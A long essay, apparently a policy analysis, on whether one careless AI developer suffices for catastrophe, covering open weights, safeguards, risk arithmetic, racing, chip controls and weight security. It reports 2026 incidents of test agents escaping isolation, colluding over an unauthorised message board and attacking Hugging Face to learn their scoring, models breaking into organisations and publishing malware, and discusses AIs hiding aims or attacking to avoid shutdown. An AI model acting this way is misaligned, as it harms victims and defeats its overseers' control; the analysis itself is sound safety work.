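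More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accept that the risks are "real and distinct", but argue that outside researchers find and fix more vulnerabilities when they can examine a model, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. Several signatories sell or publish open-weight models, or sell the chips that run them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company publishes no weights, replied that openness was at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's argument about defence, but it doesn't show that safeguards survive publication, which is what matters for the carelessness premise.

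### Safeguards meant to last

If a developer could build a safeguard that survived other people's modifications, its precautions would still apply when others used the weights. Researchers have tried several approaches, and Bengio and colleagues reviewed the results in their November 2025 update.

Unlearning is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model that already has it, but retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples can bring the knowledge back. Researchers have also tried suppressing particular concepts inside the network. This protects against some forms of misuse, but people with the skill to retrain a model can often undo it.

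Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this more robust against misuse of open-weight models than the other methods. Filtering seems to work better for complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text. That is encouraging because the catastrophe version of the argument is about complex abilities.

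Filtering is still unreliable, because training datasets are so large that a developer can hardly be sure of finding everything harmful. Removing material may also make the model less useful, which loses the developer money. This problem is worst for hacking, which depends on the same programming skills that make a model most valuable. A developer might lose very little by filtering out material on biological weapons, but filtering out hacking could ruin its product. Users can also give a filtered model the missing documents themselves, if they can find them.

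Only the developer who pretrains a model can filter the pretraining data, and it has to do so before training starts. A small number of companies could therefore protect everybody who later builds on their models, which makes filtering one of the few precautions that get easier when few developers can afford to train from scratch. The protection ends once a single developer releases an equally capable open-weight model trained without filtering. Bengio and colleagues consider the techniques for protecting open-weight models immature overall.

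#### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

A developer can also test what its model could do if someone removed its safeguards. OpenAI did a version of this in August 2025 before publishing gpt-oss-120b. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on biology questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for a human expert. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new capabilities relevant to biological risk, and it released the model.

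The decision makes sense if the developer judges marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. R1 and Kimi K2 are on the internet, so another model of similar ability adds little. OpenAI's test was more serious than those most followers publish, and the company could have withheld the unwelcome part of the result.

When many developers judge their releases by marginal risk, though, each release raises the baseline for the next. If every company publishes a model slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, no company ever takes a large step, but the total risk still grows without limit. A careful developer that reasons this way can end up releasing models almost as dangerous as those of the least careful developer.

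### Failures at the leading laboratories

The intruders that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026 were AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and published its findings in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, and they seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test would score them.

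At the end of July Anthropic also disclosed failures. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured, some as far back as April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Another was Claude Opus 4.7, which refused SaferAI's requests so often that one test had to stop, so a model's refusals to its users are evidently a poor guide to how well its developer can contain it.

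Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in the summer ratings, so their failures are evidence against the view that leading developers are more careful than those catching up. This evidence matters most for the loss-of-control version of the argument. Both accidents happened during tests for dangerous capabilities, which are themselves a precaution. A developer that never tested its models for hacking would not have had this accident, but it might have learned of the ability only after release. The leaders also run the most capable models, so agents that escape their containment are more dangerous than a follower's would be.

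Uneven reporting also weakens these comparisons. The public knows about the leaders' failures because Hugging Face noticed the intruders, the companies published accounts and METR was able to investigate. No comparable record exists for DeepSeek or xAI. They may have had no such accidents, or they may have had some that they did not disclose or, if their monitoring was poor, did not notice.

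## How many careless developers does it take to cause a catastrophe?

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 did real damage, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The sufficiency premise requires a far larger failure that nobody else can contain. A single careless developer would be enough for some dangers, but for others that depends on how strong the developer's system is compared with everyone else's.

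### The arithmetic of many developers

Suppose each of n developers has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, and their failures are independent, so one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. Each developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

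If p is 2 per cent, P is about 10 per cent for five developers, 18 per cent for ten and 64 per cent for fifty. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has measured p. P also rises over time. If p is a constant yearly risk of 2 per cent, P for five developers reaches about 64 per cent after ten years.

Real developers' risks are not independent, because they use similar network designs, training methods and safety tests, and some start from the same open-weight models. If all failures came from one flaw in a shared method, either every developer would fail or none would, and the chance of at least one failure would stay at 2 per cent however many developers there were. If half of each developer's risk were shared and the other half independent, that chance would be about 6 per cent for five developers and 40 per cent for fifty.

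Each developer's risk also depends on whether AI can cause such a catastrophe at all, and the answer is the same for all of them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that it can't, and that if it can, each developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing one. The average risk per developer is still 2 per cent, but the total risk from fifty developers is now about 44 per cent, and adding more developers can't raise it above 50 per cent.

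The formula also assumes that all developers are equally dangerous. The table instead gives a careful developer a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one a 20 per cent chance.

| Developers | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 9 careful | 4.4% |
| 9 careful, 1 careless | 23.5% |
| 19 careful, 1 careless | 27.3% |
| 9 careful, 2 careless | 38.8% |

Adding ten more careful developers would raise the total risk by about 4 percentage points, while adding one more careless developer would raise it by about 15. The carefulness of new developers therefore matters more than their number. If the nine careful developers eliminated their own risk, the total would fall only from 23.5 to 20 per cent. Halving the careless developer's risk would reduce it to 14 per cent.

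These sums treat each developer's risk as fixed and unaffected by the others. In practice, developers may copy, race or restrain one another.

### When well-meaning developers disagree

A group can end up taking a harmful step even if every member is trying to do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what happens when any one member can act for everybody. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

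In the model, N agents each consider the same initiative, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. The initiative has a true value V*, which is the same whoever carries it out and may be negative. Each agent estimates this value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent and no more likely to be too high than too low. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, then a harmful initiative goes ahead with probability

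P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors in agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the initiative's true value is −1. A lone agent wrongly goes ahead about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. The agent with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group. Having many agents helps when the initiative is beneficial, because one agent's excessive caution cannot block it.

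Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The unilateralist's curse weakens a common reply to the carelessness premise, which is that no serious company would knowingly release something terrible, because a company that sincerely misjudged the danger could still release it.

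"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that agents become less willing to act alone, enough to cancel the bias toward action. Agents can share their evidence, vote, or let one member decide. Even giving the decision to the tallest member would work, because that person is no more likely than anyone else to be an optimist. An agent who can't consult the others can ask what the initiative is probably worth if everyone else has rejected it. When true values cluster around zero with the same spread as the errors, each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1.

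A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, similarly argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid the curse. But this protects the group only if every member is willing to hold back. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each alter the climate. Four agree to obey a majority vote, but the vote does nothing to stop the fifth, which intends to go ahead regardless.

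They also admit that conformity might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that the curse could still be real if something else, such as excessive deference to authority, had been holding people back too much.

Unlike the model's agents, AI developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors are probably correlated, which weakens the curse. But they also profit from releasing models. If the prospect of profit makes each of four developers release a model whenever its estimate exceeds −0.5 instead of 0, the chance of a wrong release rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

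### Why more competitors may mean less caution

Competition can also make each developer more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

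µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by abandoning all precautions. If µ is 5, doing so makes up only a fifth of the difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The enmity e runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

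The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, or ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = µ / (en)

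or complete safety if the result is more than 1. The safety level falls as n rises because a team with little chance of winning has less to lose by gambling.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
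|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More competitors usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak one less likely to win.

Today's developers are probably closest to the bottom row, because they see one another's benchmark scores soon after each release, though they can't see unreleased models. In that row, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its closest rival catches up. The retreat of four leading companies from their pledges to pause development fits this pattern, although they may have had other reasons.

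Racing makes the total risk grow faster than in the earlier calculation, because p rises with n. If doubling the number of developers from five to ten also raised each one's risk from 2 to 4 per cent, the total would be 34 per cent rather than 18.

The model has only one winner, however, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so it can help explain why the leaders might cut corners, but it leaves out the follower who reaches the same capability two years later. It also assumes that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking. Real developers don't, and may be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

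### When a single failure is enough

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" uses two imaginary technologies to show when one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. In both cases, five semi-skilled people can build a weapon in a year. If the weapon is a single bulky nuclear device with a yield of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, although terrorism would become much more dangerous. If it is a biological agent that can kill billions after being released in one place, civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. Devastating civilisation would therefore take many successful nuclear attacks but only one successful biological attack.

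Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves "the apocalyptic residual". They may be extremely rare. But suppose a million people have a model that can help build a weapon capable of such destruction, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it successfully. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. If devastation required a hundred successes, it would almost certainly not happen, because the expected number is only one.

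In the misuse version of the argument, one careless developer can be enough to cause a catastrophe if it publishes the weights of a model that can help a small group kill billions. This depends on a weapon that deadly being possible and on the model supplying what the group lacked. Bostrom doesn't claim to have proved his vulnerable world hypothesis, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

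In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, discusses a stricter version of Bostrom's hypothesis. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity, whereas Bostrom's hypothesis also covers expensive and difficult technologies. Nielsen's main historical example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 members by the mid-1990s, some with scientific training, and tried to bring about an apocalypse. It made the nerve gas sarin and also tried to use biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than its leaders wanted.

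Aum shows that the motive exists even in organised groups with money, and that mass killing was hard for such a group without AI. Nielsen worries that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, would give such groups the competence Aum lacked.

Nielsen uses fire as an example of immense damage that is cheap to cause. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, and it can kill many people and cause billions of dollars in damage. US fire losses in 2014 came to $55 billion, and fire protection cost a further $273 billion. But fire also shows that a society can live with a destructive power that everyone has, if it can afford the protection and the protection arrives in time.

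A developer can cause a disaster without being careless in the ordinary sense. Before the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, physicists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The real yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942, physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but correctly calculated that it would not. Bostrom points out that it was lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation and not in the earlier one.

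### Can stronger AI contain a weaker system?

A single careless developer may not be enough to cause a catastrophe through loss of control. The main reason for doubt is that a runaway AI system needs computers, money and access to other people's systems, and stronger AI may be guarding all of these. An engineered virus, by contrast, is just as deadly if somebody else owns a better laboratory.

Suppose a follower reaches a dangerous capability six months after the leaders and then loses control of its system. By then the leaders will probably have more capable models and more computing power, and they will have had six months to look for weaknesses. Paul Christiano expects that other advanced systems will already exist when one first becomes able to defeat humanity, which supports this view. If the leaders can contain the follower's system, a careless follower is much less dangerous than a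 careless leader, because nobody has a stronger system to contain the leader's.

An AI system doesn't have to be superintelligent to be a threat. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the website Cold Takes, argues that systems of roughly human ability could defeat humans if they had greater numbers and more resources and worked together. A trailing developer with few chips is less likely to lose control of that many copies, although a runaway system might spread to computers it rented or broke into.

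Weak systems might also attack before they have a good chance of winning. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a system that expects its operators to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It may also overestimate its chances. This makes early attacks more likely, but they are also easier to defeat because the defenders are still stronger.

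The reply is that a stronger defender can still lose if attack is easier than defence. An attacker may need to find only one weakness in everything the defender has to protect. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox are an example, since better models elsewhere don't help someone whose browser is out of date.

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Besides the advantage of attackers, Byrnes cites limited resources and people's reluctance to trust even a good AGI. An AGI that needs its owners' permission to act may be too slow or too restricted to stop one that doesn't. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The options he considers feasible are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, or relying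 on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct or switch off.

Defenders also have to notice the danger. The blog post *AI Safety in the Presence of Multiple ASI Systems* describes a scenario in which nine laboratories build safe AGI and a tenth builds an unsafe one. People would see mostly safe systems and might conclude that the safety problem is solved. The unsafe system could hide its aims and carry out plans over years.

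In another of the post's scenarios, Russia hurries to match American and Chinese systems and builds an unsafe one. Its government gradually trusts the system with more of the state, including surveillance. Because Russia has nuclear weapons and can refuse inspectors, other countries might not be able to intervene even if their own AI were stronger and had detected the problem. The author thinks the only defence would probably be more AI.

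These arguments show how containment could fail, but none gives a probability. They are strongest against the idea that the leaders' advantage will automatically protect everyone. Containment would depend on what the leaders do with their advantage, how long it lasts, and how well ordinary institutions and computer systems can defend themselves.

### Does every system have to be safe?

Nielsen thinks aligning individual systems doesn't remove the danger, because the basic problem is the power ASI gives its users, whether or not any system escapes human control. An aligned ASI might refuse to design a virus, but armies and intelligence agencies will want systems that answer them without restrictions, and some open-source developers will object to the restrictions on principle. He describes alignment as unstable under proliferation, because seeking the truth is a clear goal, while restrictions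 depend on values that people keep disputing.

Nielsen expects that unless a single organisation with an aligned ASI completely dominates the world, others will build their own, with conflicting aims. He thinks this would probably lead to disaster without forms of government that hardly exist today. He also thinks alignment research can add to the danger by making AI more attractive to customers. For example, training on human ratings of its answers made ChatGPT far more polite, and he believes ChatGPT's commercial success helped start the race to ASI.

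Nielsen is right that one developer's alignment work can't control what others do with their systems, but it is less clear that the work makes matters worse. If stronger systems have to contain weaker ones, the stronger ones need to be aligned, and Nielsen accepts that aligned systems are necessary. He admits that the evidence on both sides is partly toy models and rough arguments. He also expects the first ASI to be extremely expensive, and the containment argument depends on how differences in money and expertise would affect competition between several ASIs, which he says he doesn't know.

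In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne come close to saying that every extremely powerful system must be safe. They consider four ways humanity might survive: science might never produce extremely powerful AI, people might ban it, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or we might reliably detect and disable systems that try to.

If some powerful systems turned out to be indifferent to humanity and left Earth without harming anyone, laboratories would go back to building systems they could profit from, and any of these might be dangerous. A few harmless systems therefore would not rule out a later catastrophe.

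Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that humans can keep detecting and disabling dangerous systems over thousands of years. Overseers make mistakes, shutdown switches fail, and small risks accumulate across many systems and places. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within a thousand years is 63 per cent. Keeping it below 5 per cent would require a yearly risk below about one in 20,000. Cappelen and colleagues expect AI to help make other AI safer, but they expect periods when dangerous new abilities develop faster than the protections.

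They consider whether several misaligned systems might keep one another in check, so that none could destroy humanity. They treat this as an unusual form of oversight and think it would face the same problem, since the balance would have to last through every period in which one system gained an advantage over the others.

Their standard is very demanding, because they want humanity to survive for thousands of years. Over a decade or two, a world with a few unsafe systems could have much better odds, especially if those systems were weak. Their calculation multiplies the chances that each of the four ways of surviving fails, and has no term for the number of developers. If each way has an even chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 per cent. But more developers would make the third way harder. If each of ten had an independent 90 per cent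 chance of building systems with safe goals, the chance that all ten succeeded would be only 35 per cent.

A careless developer might even improve humanity's prospects by causing an accident serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to survive. Cappelen and colleagues think such an accident could lead to a ban on more powerful AI, much as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. The accident would have to be clearly an AI system's fault, and hard to blame on something the developer could easily fix. The break-ins of 2026 did not fit this description well, since Anthropic could blame its models' intrusions on misconfigured tests.

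## Can the spread of capability be stopped or slowed?

If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, governments have a strong reason to keep the number of capable developers small. Whether they can depends on what has already spread. The basic recipe for a language model is public and can't be recalled. But somebody still controls most of the advanced chips, the unpublished weights and, to a lesser degree, the skilled people.

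Skilled people are the hardest of these to control. Companies can pay staff to stay, and courts can punish those who take files when they leave, but an engineer who changes employer keeps what they have learned. New experts also appear quickly. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, quotes Liang telling investors that shortages of AI talent last only two or three years because so many people train for the work. Most policy proposals therefore concentrate on chips and weights.

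### A programme borrowed from arms control

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known programme, a three-part plan for nonproliferation. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments already try to do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

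- Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them out of the wrong hands. Sellers would need licences and would report resales, and inspectors would check that chips are where the buyer said they would be. Chips could also verify their own location and stop working if somebody moved them without permission.
- Information security means protecting weights and sensitive research from hackers, spies and disloyal employees.
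- AI security means fitting safeguards to the models themselves, so that the public can use them without getting help with weapons. Developers would also check the identity of customers who need sensitive abilities, such as virologists.

The programme is part of a larger strategy that also covers deterrence between rival states and economic competition. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival governments to cooperate on nonproliferation because none of them wants terrorists to have such weapons. American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to slow China. They don't directly stop a terrorist from downloading a finished model, but they can delay when he gets it, because Chinese companies publish nearly all of the best open-weight models, and a company that trains its next model later also publishes it later.

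### Why chips are the usual choke point

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes an influential description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable, and produced via an extremely concentrated supply chain". Each of these properties makes compute easier to govern. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it needs a large building and a lot of electricity. Only one owner can hold a given chip, whereas any number of people can hold copies of the same file. Officials can count chips and estimate how large a model those chips could train.

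The supply chain for advanced AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers want, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A few governments can therefore restrict the supply of chips, something they could not do with research papers.

Kembery mainly argues that this advantage may not last. Dangerous abilities could come from small models, from training spread over many small sites, or from open weights that someone else has already paid to train. Controls on compute would miss all of these.

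### Chip controls in late 2026

The United States introduced broad restrictions on selling advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. Nvidia had been designing chips just below the first limits, and the second set of rules covered those too. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the licensing requirements to the whole world, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the extension.

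This left a large gap, because Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand imported far more AI chips than their economies would suggest. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, now holds that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which surprised much of the industry.

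On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a Chinese company or one based in another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips already abroad can come under the rule if a data centre later starts renting them out in this way, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

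The limit is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and the rule adds together data centres that share work. That is far too little to train a new frontier model, but enough to train an older one. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, needed almost 2.8 million chip-hours for its final training run. That run would take about five months on 750 similar chips, so a Chinese company could train something like V3 at one foreign site without exceeding the limit.

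American policy is also inconsistent. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Reuters reports that his administration then approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for Chinese companies by the end of May 2026. That is more than the total of about 750,000 AI chips that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, expected to make in all of 2026, according to Transformer, although approval does not guarantee delivery and the chips differ in quality.

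#### Smuggling

The strongest public evidence of chip smuggling comes from a criminal case, Operation Gatekeeper. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that an American, Alan Hao Hsu, and his Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. The network used front buyers, relabelled the chips with an invented brand and declared them as generic computer parts. If each chip cost $30,000, which is a rough guess, this would be about 5,000 chips, more than twice the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3.

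Larger cases have not yet led to convictions. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The servers were nominally for a company in Bangkok. The accused allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels from real servers to dummies meant to pass inspection, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Authorities have also arrested a man over servers containing $300 million worth of chips.

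Nobody knows how many export-restricted chips have been smuggled into China. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said for years that he had seen no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

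Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in, but the company opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make such checks compulsory. The bill would put into practice part of what Hendrycks and colleagues call compute security. Without compulsory checks, officials have to rely largely on paperwork, which smugglers can forge.

#### Where did Kimi K3's chips come from?

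*White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia GB300 chips, which are from the Blackwell generation, and said that some of them were in Thailand. He wrote that this was "likely to train its AI models". Kratsios claimed to know that Moonshot had access to the chips, but he only inferred what it used them for.

A separate account from unnamed sources supports the main claim but gives a different location. The technology outlet The Information reported that Moonshot had trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips at two or more Chinese cloud providers, because no single provider had enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Both accounts may be true, since a company can use chips in two countries, but neither includes evidence that outsiders can check. If they are right,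 chip controls leak, but Moonshot still depended on American chips and had trouble finding enough of them.

#### What Liang's numbers mean

Liang said he needed 200,000 Huawei chips and could get only 16,000. OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* explains that 200,000 was his estimate for one very large model, with about 800 billion parameters active at a time, and that 50,000 Nvidia GB300s would do the same job. The 16,000 chips were Huawei's allocation to DeepSeek, which Liang said also had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told investors that other Chinese companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

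By a rough estimate, DeepSeek was short of chips by a factor of about four, rather than the factor of twelve implied by the two famous numbers. Liang counted the 16,000 Huawei chips as about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B series, and Chinese media treat one B200 as two H100s. DeepSeek would then have the equivalent of about 28,000 H-series chips, against the 100,000 or more it needed for the large model. This comparison is crude, and a company with fewer chips can also train for longer. According to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, Liang still called computing power the biggest constraint and said China's main gap with the United States was in resources rather than technical knowledge.

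The shortage may ease. Huawei expects its next chip in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Liang thinks Huawei's performance will catch up with Nvidia's within a few years, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026). Supporters of export controls generally accept that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, but they argue that this takes years and that the delay matters.

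### What it would take to keep weights from a state

Chip controls don't stop someone who has stolen a finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and tampering with hardware before delivery. It defines five levels of security, of which the lowest is meant to stop amateurs, the third criminal gangs and insiders, and the fifth the most capable states, even when the theft is a top priority for them.

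Nevo and colleagues thought that developers could not yet reach the fifth level and would need years of work and help from national security agencies to do so. Some of the measures are familiar, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and hiring outsiders to try to steal them. Others would change how a company works. Researchers would train models on networks cut off from the internet, and special hardware would let customers use a model without exposing its weights.

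One proposed defence relies on the size of the weights. K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes. If a data centre physically limited its outgoing connection to one megabyte a second, a thief would need at least 32 days to copy them. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens a second to customers. Real services need more capacity, and a thief might compress the file or carry out a disk, but the limit would give guards time to notice the theft.

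All this is expensive and slows research, and the developer bears the cost alone while competitors and the public share the benefit. Governments could require it or help to pay. OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test in July 2026, which suggests that even a leading developer struggles to keep a network closed, although no weights were stolen in that case.

### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

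Both sides of the debate over whether AI can be contained cite nuclear weapons. The physics has been public for more than eighty years, yet only nine countries have the bomb.

Scientists did try to keep the physics secret. Richard Rhodes tells the story in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986). Early in 1939, soon after German chemists had split the uranium atom, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a chain reaction might be possible if each split atom released more than one neutron on average, so that one splitting could set off the next. Szilard asked colleagues in America and France not to publish measurements of these neutrons. Enrico Fermi, in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in March and April. The Americans then published too, and within weeks of the April paper German scientists had written to their government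 about uranium explosives.

This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one group's refusal undid everyone else's restraint. Secrecy worked better in 1940, when American journals began holding back papers on fission. One unpublished measurement showed that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists tested impure graphite, got a poor result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how much this mattered. But stopping publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin.

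#### Skills that nobody writes down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as published physics. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Designers they interviewed stressed how long it takes to learn which approximations to trust.

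Later bomb programmes support them. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from its spies, but did not explode a copy until 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work on the original, but did not test its own bomb until 1952. The Manhattan Project had taken about three years. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if every country stopped designing weapons for a generation, much of the skill would die out and people would have to reinvent it.

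However, the later programmes were also short of money and material. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a plausible design in about three years, but they did not have to build it.

Unwritten skill seems to be a weaker barrier in AI than in weapons. Someone learning to train models can rent a few chips, run a small experiment and see the result the same day, whereas a bomb designer can rarely test anything. Rethink Priorities' finding that money can partly make up for missing skill supports this, as does Liang's view that talent shortages soon pass.

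#### The material and the choice

Fuel is a larger barrier to building a nuclear bomb than design. More than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 per cent. Libya later bought uranium-enriching centrifuges from a Pakistani smuggling network, but gave up its programme in 2003 without ever having a working enrichment plant.

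Many countries that could build a bomb have chosen not to. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Japan and Germany have had the industry to build one for decades, but they rely on American protection and have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. So nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because fissile material is hard to make and partly because of politics.

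### Where the comparison fails

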